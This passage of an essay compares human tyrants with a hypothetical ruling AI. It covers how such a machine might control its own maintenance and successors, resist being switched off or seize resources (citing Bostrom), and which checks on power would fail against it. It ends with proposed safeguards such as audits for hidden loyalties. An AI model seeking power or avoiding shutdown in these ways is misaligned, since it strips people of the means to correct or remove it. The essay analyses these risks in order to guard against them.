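Death limits how long any human tyrant can rule. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. A tyrant's death doesn't always help, and North Korea's ruling family has kept power through the deaths of two leaders. But a successor at least has to win the loyalty of the army and the party again, and may have different aims.

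A machine has no natural lifespan, though it needs electricity and spare parts, and its operators could replace it with a version that had other aims. But if it controlled its own maintenance and chose its own successors, people would never get the chance for change that a dictator's death brings. Davidson and colleagues add that human coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by building AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. People not yet born could then live under the wishes of someone who died centuries earlier, an extreme form of what Lewis feared.

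Machines might also have an advantage over human rulers in not caring about status. Much human cruelty is meant to humiliate people or make them acknowledge someone else's importance. A machine that didn't mind what we thought of it would have no reason to demand flattery or punish an insult. It also wouldn't need to declare itself superior, so people would lose a warning sign they have learned to look for. Indifference to status doesn't guarantee restraint, either. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a machine might take a city's electricity supply without feeling any contempt for the people who lived there.

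### Which checks would survive

Human and artificial rulers differ most where a check on their power depends on their need for people. The last column below covers a hypothetical machine that has weapons and no longer needs human labour, which no existing system comes close to.

| Check | Against a human ruler | Against such a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing orders | Soldiers and officials can stop a crime or expose it | Fails, because other machines carry out the orders |
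| Strikes and tax revolts | The ruler loses labour and income | Fails, because machines produce the wealth |
| Uprising | Crowds can outnumber the troops or win them over | Probably fails against automated surveillance and weapons |
| Death | Every reign ends | Fails, unless the equipment does |
| Courts and elections | Work while officials and soldiers respect the result | Work only if something can still enforce the result |
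| Rivals | Other leaders and states can resist | May survive if rivals control systems of similar strength |
| Inspection | Nobody can read a ruler's mind | Developers can examine and test the machine before giving it power |
| Switching off | Has no equivalent short of killing the ruler | Works early on, and perhaps not later |

If a king and a machine had the same power over people, they would dominate them equally, so the reply from power is right that a master's power is what makes it dangerous. But the reply is wrong if it implies that a machine would be no harder to remove than a king. Most of the ways people have found to bring down a tyrant work by withdrawing their help, and they would fail against a machine that didn't need it. They would also fail against a human tyrant whose soldiers and workers were all machines. That danger seems likely to come sooner, because it requires only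 obedient machines, not ones with ambitions of their own.

We can inspect a machine and switch it off, which we can't do with a human ruler, and these powers are real advantages as long as we keep them. They are most reliable before the machine has any authority, so what people do at that stage matters a great deal. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers let independent experts search their systems for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. They also propose that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. That rule would apply to a president or a company director whatever he thought of his own abilities, and it would leave fewer weapons within reach of a disloyal machine.
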